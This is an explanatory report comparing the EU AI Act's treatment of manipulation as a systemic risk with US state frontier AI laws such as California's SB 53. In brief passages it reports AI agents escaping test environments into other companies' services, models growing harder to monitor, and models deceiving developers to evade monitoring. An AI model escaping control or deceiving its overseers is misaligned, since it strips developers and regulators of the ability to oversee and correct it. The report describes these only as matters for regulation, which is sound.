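# Manipulation as a systemic risk in EU AI law and its absence from US frontier AI bills

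## The EU and US rules for the most capable AI models

The European Union and several US states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to look for large-scale dangers in those models and to reduce or report them. Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), developers must consider harm to fundamental rights and to society, and the code of practice that accompanies the Act lists the manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour among the risks to assess. California's law, on which New York largely modelled its own, covers only mass casualties, very large property damage and a short list of incidents that could cause them. Brussels and Washington now disagree about whether laws on frontier AI (the American term for AI at the leading edge of capability) should cover manipulation, and much of the disagreement depends on what these laws require.

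### Which models the AI Act treats as risky

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it covers AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as a CV-screening tool, and classifies them by how dangerous their use is. One chapter covers the models these products are built on. *Article 3*, in the copy hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, whatever product it ends up in. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are the standard examples, since the same model can draft letters, write code and answer medical questions. Software that only finds tumours in scans falls outside the definition, however well it does so.

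The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises this part of the Act and has set an approximate threshold for which models count as general-purpose. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) to train it and if it can produce language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes roughly this much computation. The threshold is only a guide, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what the Act means.

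The heavier duties apply to a much smaller class, general-purpose models *with systemic risk*. Whether a model belongs to that class depends on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises whenever a stronger model appears.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces that article of the Act as amended to July 2026, sets out two ways a model can enter the class. The model may have high-impact capabilities, as assessed by technical evaluations and benchmarks, or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission must update this threshold as the technology changes,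 and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

A developer can contest the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue in the same notification that the model is not among the most capable or poses no systemic risk for other reasons. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Releasing a model as open source does not exempt it from these duties, though it lightens some of the duties on ordinary general-purpose models.

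### Systemic risk, taken apart

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in a single long sentence. Each part of it matters for manipulation.

Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Harm that an older, smaller model could do just as well does not obviously qualify, so anyone who doubts that frontier models persuade better than small ones could argue that manipulation falls outside the definition.

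The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", because the EU passed the Act largely as single-market legislation. The impact may come from how widely people use the models, or from harm that has already happened or that a developer could reasonably foresee. That harm may be to people's health or safety, to public security, to fundamental rights or to "the society as a whole". Since reasonably foreseeable effects count, a developer cannot simply wait for the harm to happen. The last category is very broad, and the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss.

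Lastly, the harm must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer to the companies that build on the model and their customers. For example, a flaw in one model can appear in thousands of products.

None of this mentions manipulation, elections or democracy. The link to democracy comes from recital 110. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that explain its purpose. Judges use them to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty by itself. Recital 110's examples of systemic risk include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, negative effects on "democratic processes", and the "dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It also lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that escape human control, and disinformation that threatens democratic values. It therefore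 covers both the physical catastrophes that worry American legislators and the harms from speech that they have kept out of their frontier laws. It also groups false content with illegal content, although much false content is lawful to publish.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

A developer whose model is in the class (the Act calls it a *provider*) has four extra duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the full text. In short, the provider must:

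- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models;
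- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but it gives almost no detail on how to do so and does not require them to block any kind of statement. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies that detail. Its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to write a risk framework, assess four specified risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and any others they identify, and report to the AI Office before putting a model on the market. Signatories must set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance and use them to decide whether to go ahead. As Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) pointed out, they choose these criteria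 themselves.

Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Article 55(2) reserves a stronger benefit for them, a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume a provider complies. People often misstate the Code's legal status, and CSET, for example, described its signatories as enjoying this presumption. The Code's own statement of objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would by another route.

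Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of doing so. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Code's list of four risks therefore doesn't bind Meta, but the broad definition in Article 3(65) does, and the Code is the obvious yardstick for the Commission to use in judging whatever Meta offers instead.

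### When the duties began, and who enforces them

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, did not postpone these duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the law's delay concerns high-risk AI systems such as recruitment tools, though many businesses got the impression that the EU had postponed the whole Act.

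According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now demand information or access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August 2026, with additional Article 55 questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of their test environments and got into other companies' services. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that formal investigations were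 also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A month earlier she had said in an interview, carried in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that the present risks lay mainly in cybersecurity. Early enforcement therefore gives little guidance on how the AI Office will handle manipulation.

These duties are easily confused with Article 5 of the Act, which bans certain AI practices outright. The list of banned practices in the European Commission's *AI Act* begins with "harmful AI-based manipulation and deception". The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers particular systems and uses, whereas under Article 55 a developer must manage risks across everything its model might do.

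The Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law on online platforms, also uses the term "systemic risk". Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF) at the European University Institute notes that the DSA never defines systemic risk. The law instead lists categories, including civic discourse and elections. Roughly, the DSA covers what spreads on a platform, and the AI Act covers the technology that may have produced it. On 2 December 2026, for example, an AI Act ban took effect on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The same day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping such apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes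 amid gender violence pushback* (2026). American complaints of European censorship are mostly about the DSA.

### The American state laws

Congress had passed no general statute on frontier AI models by October 2026, but states had begun passing their own. California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the number of such companies at about five to eight, including Meta.

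Those companies must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce *catastrophic risk*, in brief, the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind. Developers must also publish a transparency report before they release a model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Brookings notes that California is stricter than the EU in one respect, because its frameworks are public, whereas the EU's paperwork goes mostly to the regulator. That seems right, since signatories of the Code publish summaries only under limited conditions.

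New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). The legislature's June 2025 version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million and brought the Act close to California's law, including its $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois has also legislated, with SB 315.

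SB 53 is *speech-neutral* because its duties arise from physical harm, financial harm or loss of control over a model, regardless of the views expressed in the model's output on contested matters. American legislators have a constitutional reason to prefer this design.

### Rules about content, and three kinds of influence

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging the freedom of speech, and American courts first ask whether a rule is content-based or content-neutral. A *content-based* rule can be applied only by looking at what a statement says. A law against false claims about a candidate in the month before an election is content-based, since an official has to read the claim and decide whether it is false. A *content-neutral* rule ignores the message, such as a ban on loudspeakers in residential streets after ten at night, which a police officer could enforce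 without understanding the broadcast. Courts usually review content-based rules most strictly and strike many of them down. European courts also protect expression, but they tend to weigh a restriction against its purpose without giving this distinction the same force.

The other set of terms describes how one party changes another's mind. A campaigner going door to door before a vote on a school tax might explain what the tax would pay for and show a householder the budget. That is *persuasion*, because she offers reasons that he can see and weigh. If she tells him the school will close without the money, knowing that it won't, that is *deception*, because she means him to believe something false. If she knows from a data file that he lost a child, and steers the conversation there so that he signs before he has thought about it, that is *manipulation*, even if everything she says is true.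 Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a weakness or bypassing a person's judgement.

The borders between persuasion, deception and manipulation are blurry, and good persuaders often appeal to emotion. The distinction matters in law because a regulator can look for deception by comparing statements with the facts, while manipulation may involve no false statements. The Code uses *harmful manipulation* to mean the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

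| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | US states: SB 53 as the example |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Harms | Systemic risk to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; the Code names harmful manipulation | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind |
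| Duties | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| Enforcer | The Commission, through its AI Office; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and withdrawal of a model | The state attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |

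## Why the EU counts manipulation and threats to democracy as systemic risks

The case for counting manipulation as a systemic risk starts with the text of the EU AI Act. Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights and "the society as a whole" alongside public health and safety, and Article 1 includes protecting democracy and the rule of law among the Act's aims. A developer that tested its model for help with nerve agents, but not for what it could do in an election campaign, would have assessed risks to only part of what the law protects.

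Politicians who negotiated the Act have defended this view. In 2025, eight of them wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen to protest a draft of the Code of Practice that seemed to weaken the duties on rights and democracy. They included Brando Benifei, who had steered the law through the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states in the talks. The eight warned that a leading provider might adopt more extreme political positions or make it easier to manipulate an election from abroad, which could deeply affect Europe's economy and democracy.

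Scale is another part of the argument. According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European office of the digital-rights group CDT, the most capable models will amplify existing risks because so many applications depend on them. The final Code reflects some of this thinking. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues treat a risk's growth with a model's reach as a reason to consider it systemic. A few companies also supply the models behind many of the chatbots and writing tools that European voters use. But a model that most voters use may still change few votes, and only experiments can show how many.

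Samwald and colleagues also give weight to harm that takes "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to undo. They don't mention elections at this point, but manipulating an election can cause this kind of harm. Courts can annul a vote but rarely do, and a parliament that owes its majority to forged recordings may legislate for four or five years before the next election.

Influence through a chatbot is also hard for outsiders to see. A party's rivals can read a misleading poster and reply to it, but nobody else reads a voter's private conversation with a chatbot, and the voter may not notice the influence either. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation emphasizes long exchanges and people who "cannot reasonably detect" the influence.

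Other parts of the AI Act cover little of this, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025). To enforce Article 5's ban on manipulative AI, a regulator must show significant harm and a direct causal link between the system and that harm. The Act's high-risk rules apply to elections only when a system is intended to influence the vote. A general chatbot has no such intended purpose, even if a campaign later uses it to influence voters. A duty on the model's developer fills part of this gap, because the developer must consider foreseeable uses it never intended.

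None of these arguments proves that AI models are swaying elections. The Code relies here on the precautionary principle, which in EU law allows authorities to act against a serious risk before the science is complete. Signatories accept that the principle matters most when there is too little data for a full assessment, and that they should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research. A signatory therefore can't drop manipulation from its assessment just because studies disagree. Anyone who wants firm evidence before a duty applies will find this the least convincing part of the case.

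### What Appendix 1 contains

The European Commission publishes the Code in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Appendix 1 of the safety and security chapter lists the risks. Appendix 1.1 opens with five types taken from Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

Signatories must then draw on a longer list of examples when identifying the risks their own model could pose. Some examples concern physical and economic harm, such as major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure. Others concern rights and politics, such as privacy, non-discrimination, concentration of power, "democratic processes" and "freedom of expression and information". Appendix 1.1 also lists "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content", including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared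 without consent.

The chapter's wording on content goes further than the Act. Recital 110 mentions illegal, false and discriminatory content, and the drafters added "hateful" and "radicalising". The chapter's glossary doesn't define those two words or "false". But the same list also includes freedom of expression, so a company that trained its model to refuse all questions about immigration, for example, could be creating one of the risks it has to consider.

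A signatory must consider these kinds of risk but need not treat all of them as systemic. Appendix 1.2 turns the three conditions in the statutory definition into a test. A company could reasonably decide that false news stories fail the test because small, old models write them well enough.

Harmful manipulation does not have to pass the test, because every signatory must assess the four specified risks whatever it thinks of the evidence. The definition in Appendix 1.4 begins with "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", so it covers what other people could do with a model. Appendix 1.3 adds that a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive is a possible source of risk. The targets must be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so the definition excludes a chatbot that persuades one pensioner to give up his savings, even though the harm is serious.

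The definition is wide because it lists persuasion among the means, and a true, well-argued leaflet is also persuasion. Only the word "distortion" excludes such a leaflet, and the Code doesn't define that word. Its glossary does define deception, as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others.

At the end of the definition, Samwald and colleagues write that such capabilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights". This is a possible consequence, so a company must assess the risk even if it sees no threat to any particular election.

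### How one company would deal with the risk

A company that has signed the Code and is about to release a new flagship model in the EU must have confirmed its risk framework at least two weeks before the release. Manipulation is on its list of risks from the start, and Measure 2.2 requires the company to write scenarios for it. One scenario might describe a consultancy that uses the model to hold 200,000 separate conversations with undecided voters in the week before a close regional election, fitting each one to what the voter has posted online. Another might describe an account that hides its use of AI and sends friendly messages to a finance minister's adviser for weeks. The Code lets the company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as they are appropriate to the risk.

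The company then gathers what others already know, for instance from published studies, incident databases and interviews with experts. Under Measure 3.2 it must also test the model with methods that are at least state of the art. These could include adversarial testing and human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model's help.

Appendix 3 requires testers in these evaluations to get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could. They must have adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one they have already tested or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Testing for manipulation is a hard problem that the Code doesn't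 solve.

The company uses the results to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

Measure 4.1 requires the company to compare its findings with *risk tiers* that it has defined in its framework. Each tier is a measurable level of capability, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. For example, a company might decide that a model enters the top tier if a ten-minute conversation with it shifts people's views on a tax question further than a trained campaigner can. If the new model already does that, the company must define a higher tier. For most other risks, a company may use a different criterion if tiers are unsuitable, but for the four specified risks it must use tiers.

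Under the requirement, a company must decide in advance what level of persuasion would be dangerous. But the company picks the level, so it could set the highest tier so high that no model would reach it for years. The company must also justify its tiers, add a safety margin, and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far, which makes this harder to do. CSET found in July 2025 that hardly any leading developers had defined acceptable risk, so even a self-chosen tier would be an improvement on earlier practice.

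The company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable (Measure 4.2). Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Measure 5.1 gives examples of safeguards, none of them compulsory. The company could filter its training data, monitor and filter the model's inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse certain requests, or at first give access only to vetted users. The safeguards it chooses must be appropriate to the risk and robust against people who try to get round them.

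Samwald and colleagues say that better safeguards target a risk while preserving a model's useful abilities, though they acknowledge that this takes more work. For manipulation, a well-targeted safeguard might stop an operator from sending thousands of tailored messages for a political party under false names, but still let the model help a student write a speech for that party. A blunt safeguard might make the model refuse all political topics, which is why some critics fear that the duties will suppress lawful speech.

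Before or at release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report. Under Measure 7.1, the report must set out the principles the company wants the model to follow, the standing instructions it gives the model (the *system prompt*), and the topics it wants the model to refuse. The Code doesn't specify any of these topics. The report must also explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, compare the risks with and without safeguards, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version on time.

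The public sees much less, and an outside researcher might never learn what tier a company had set for manipulation.

After release, the company has to monitor how people use the model, and for its most capable models it normally updates the report every six months. It must also report serious incidents. The Code sets a deadline of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. It sets no specific deadline for election interference, which would probably count as an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A company has 15 days to report those infringements, and by then the vote may be over.

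### How the list changed between drafts

The AI Office chose independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code, and they worked in public. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The European Partnership for Democracy calculated that nearly half of participants came from industry and only 11% from civil-society organisations.

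The first two drafts, of November and December 2024, put both manipulation and large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list. The third draft, of March 2025, cut that list to the four risks specified in the final Code. It moved discrimination, privacy and other fundamental-rights risks to a second list, which providers could largely ignore. Manipulation stayed on the compulsory list in every version.

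CDT objected within days. The drafters had read "specific to the high-impact capabilities" strictly, counting a risk only if it arose from capabilities that only the most advanced models have. CDT argued that this added a second test for each risk after the model had already met the threshold for systemic risk. It also argued that some risks to rights do grow with capability, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

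The drafters replied, in a passage CDT quoted, that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt better with these risks. They named the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the DSA and the Digital Markets Act. CDT examined each of these laws. Most of the AI Act's rights provisions apply to finished systems, and many products built on a powerful model don't fall into a regulated category. The DSA's risk duties apply to a model developer only if it also runs a very large platform or search engine. How the GDPR applies to models was still unsettled, and the Digital Markets Act contains no assessment of fundamental rights. These limits weaken the drafters' reply, although it does show that they considered these harms serious.

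Benifei, Artigas and their fellow negotiators made a more basic legal objection, that the capability test only decides which models the duties cover. Once a model is covered, they argued, its provider must assess every risk to health, safety, rights and society, and a voluntary code can't narrow what the legislators agreed. The wording of Article 3(65) doesn't fully support them, because it describes the *risk* as specific to high-impact capabilities. But recital 110 gives bias and threats to privacy as examples, so the legislators evidently expected such harms to qualify in some cases. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this.

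Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, criticised the third draft from the opposite direction, arguing in its *EU AI Act* (2025) that the compulsory list was too long. It considered cyber offence the only one of the four risks that developers could measure and reduce well. On manipulation, it saw "no convincing evidence" that state-of-the-art models played a major role in problems such as misinformation on platforms. It also objected that the draft let developers define "harmful" and "manipulation", although their commercial interests might conflict with public health. It argued that large companies could always produce some test with the right label, whereas small teams that depend on shared scientific methods had no accepted way to show they had done enough. It suggested moving manipulation, weapons and loss of control to the optional list until the next review.

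The drafters had tried to address such worries in their published answers to questions. They expected only 5 to 15 companies to be in the class, with a lighter process for newcomers. Oliver and colleagues had assumed the same range in the draft itself and said information from the AI Office seemed to confirm it. Hugging Face doubted the estimate because small teams were already building models that performed as well as the best.

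The final Code of July 2025 met some of each side's demands. It dropped the optional list, so signatories must now consider all five types of risk and can't ignore discrimination or privacy without going through the process. But the capability test that CDT had criticized remains one of the three conditions, so a signatory can still conclude that a rights risk isn't systemic. Small companies may comply in simpler ways, and a model no riskier than one already assessed is exempt from some requirements. Manipulation is still in the Code, with a fuller definition than Hugging Face had feared, though each company still sets its own risk tiers.

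The European Partnership for Democracy welcomed the Code's references to democratic processes and manipulation, but called the result "too vague". It wanted a separate category for civic discourse and elections, as in the DSA, with concrete threats such as cloned voices that discourage people from voting, fabricated news about candidates, and forged election records. It wrongly claimed that the Code mentions democracy-related risks only under harmful manipulation, since Appendix 1.1 also lists risks to democratic processes. But its main point stands, because a signatory can satisfy Appendix 1.1 without examining elections in detail.

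More detail would have a drawback, however. The Partnership also wanted developers to restrict certain features for political content, such as highly personalised messages at election time, and to favour "verified, non-partisan" sources. Somebody would then have to decide which content is political and which sources are non-partisan. The Code's vague wording protects democracy less, but it also keeps the AI Office out of most of those decisions.

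### Who signed, and who didn't

The final text of the Code of Practice was due by 2 May 2025, but its thirteen authors delivered it more than two months late, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies that signed would have less paperwork. Signing also gave them an informal one-year grace period, as Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes. During that year, the AI Office would treat signatories that didn't yet follow the whole Code as acting in good faith and work with them towards full compliance. The grace period ended as the Commission's enforcement powers began.

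The European Commission lets providers sign the safety chapter even if they have no model with systemic risk, so fewer companies than the 21 full signatories are assessing manipulation in practice.

Meta was the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He didn't single out manipulation. The European Partnership for Democracy argued that the refusal showed the limits of voluntary rules, and called for binding law on elections and political advertising instead.

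xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the rules would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. When the Code came out, Verfassungsblog had wondered whether the Commission would accept such partial signatures at all, and by listing xAI the Commission accepted one. The company therefore made the same commitments on harmful manipulation as OpenAI or Google, even though it rejected two-thirds of the Code's chapters.

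The signatories now meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information on the real-world use of models could add to tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Monitoring real-world use matters for manipulation because laboratory tests can measure whether a model can persuade people, but not whether anyone is using it for a covert campaign.

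### What the Commission has asked for since August 2026

When enforcement began, the Commission counted harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Virkkunen said these models "create risks on an entirely new scale", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

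The first formal requests for information focused on other issues. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The other covered safety and security, outside evaluation of models, and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, five days later than Mätzler does.

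In October the Commission was still reviewing the answers and had announced no breaches. Chinese companies had also received the requests, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab 48 (*قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions about their safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

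None of these accounts mentions manipulation. The AI Office may still have asked about it, since the requests aren't public and the extra questions under Article 55 could cover any systemic risk. The incidents of 2026 are enough to explain the emphasis on security, as no comparable case of mass manipulation had come to light.

Campaigners have had similar priorities. Uuk reports an open letter in which three organisations and several researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the Code in full, citing cyberattacks and loss of control. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. This reliance on self-declaration is at least as much of a weakness for manipulation, where the company chooses both the test and the risk tier.

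The Commission has done more about deception through another part of the AI Act, its transparency rules. Since 2 August 2026, these rules have required chatbots to identify themselves as automated, deepfakes to be labelled, and AI-generated content to carry marks that software can detect. Help Net Security reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on the rules, which the Commission says will reduce deception and manipulation. The rules partly provide the watermarking that the European Partnership for Democracy requested a year earlier. But voters can learn from a label only that a message came from AI, and a chatbot can still manipulate them after disclosing that it is automated.

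The Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts and interest groups, may yet give manipulation more attention. At its November 2026 meeting, members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of two co-chairs. They also discussed AI companions (chatbots that people use for friendship or romance) as a possible subject for their advice.

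## Why US frontier AI bills stop at mass casualties, large damage and loss of control

The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation, and no US frontier AI law has a similar requirement. California, New York and Illinois define the harm they regulate in almost the same words, and that wording derives from a California bill that never took effect.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced that bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Fortune's *California State Assembly AI Safety Bill Passes* (2024), the bill would have required developers of powerful models to take "reasonable care" against severe harm, with precautions such as a kill switch. The Assembly passed it 41 to 9 that August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

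ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* gives the definition of *critical harm* in SB 1047 that the legislature approved. The definition covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage; and damage on the same scale from a model acting largely on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human. It also covered other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

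The drafters of SB 1047 also had to decide how to treat dangerous information that anyone can look up. An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. *My takes on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post, called this unclear. The "ordinary person" of American injury law knows only basic facts, such as that ice makes roads slippery, so a developer might have been liable for repeating a specialist textbook.

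### California's definition of catastrophic risk

Wiener's second attempt was SB 53. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

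- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Theft here includes theft by false pretense, which means getting property by lying.

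SB 53 treats loss of control as one of the routes to mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, although people often describe it as a separate category of harm in these laws. A model that escapes its developer but could do only minor damage therefore poses no catastrophic risk under SB 53. The threshold for reporting incidents is lower, so a developer must tell the state about a loss of control that injures one person.

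Several exclusions narrow the definition further. Information doesn't count if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. SB 53 drops the requirement that an ordinary person be able to access it, so a developer can point to a textbook. Lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count either, nor does harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value is not property damage, so if a model's fake bankruptcy announcement wiped $2 billion off a company's market value, that loss alone would not meet the threshold.

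SB 53 covers some kinds of deception, including theft by lying. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring if this materially increases catastrophic risk, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models. But the statute does not mention models that deceive the public about politics.

The law also has no routine way to add such a harm. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on updating the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers covered. That review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk, so changing it would probably take a new bill.

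### How the thresholds changed

Two months before SB 53 passed, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed a July draft that set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Lowering the figure to 50 in the enacted version widened the bill, but most of the other changes narrowed it.

| Version | People killed or seriously injured | Financial threshold |
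|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million in damage |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property |
| SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |

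The July draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted law covers only harm from a single incident. The draft also covered a model that assisted in a cyberattack. Under the enacted law, the model must carry out the attack with no meaningful human oversight, so a criminal gang that used a model to write the code for blacking out a city could fall outside the definition. The draft's list of crimes included any "serious or violent felony", which the enacted law dropped. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, was a reportable incident in itself under the draft, but now counts only if someone is hurt.

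The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in September that the amendments answered opponents' concerns. The bill also lost its independent audit requirement, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

New York reached nearly the same result by a different process. The 2025 version of its RAISE Act, recorded in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, used SB 1047's term "critical harm" with the thresholds shown above. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them in March 2026.

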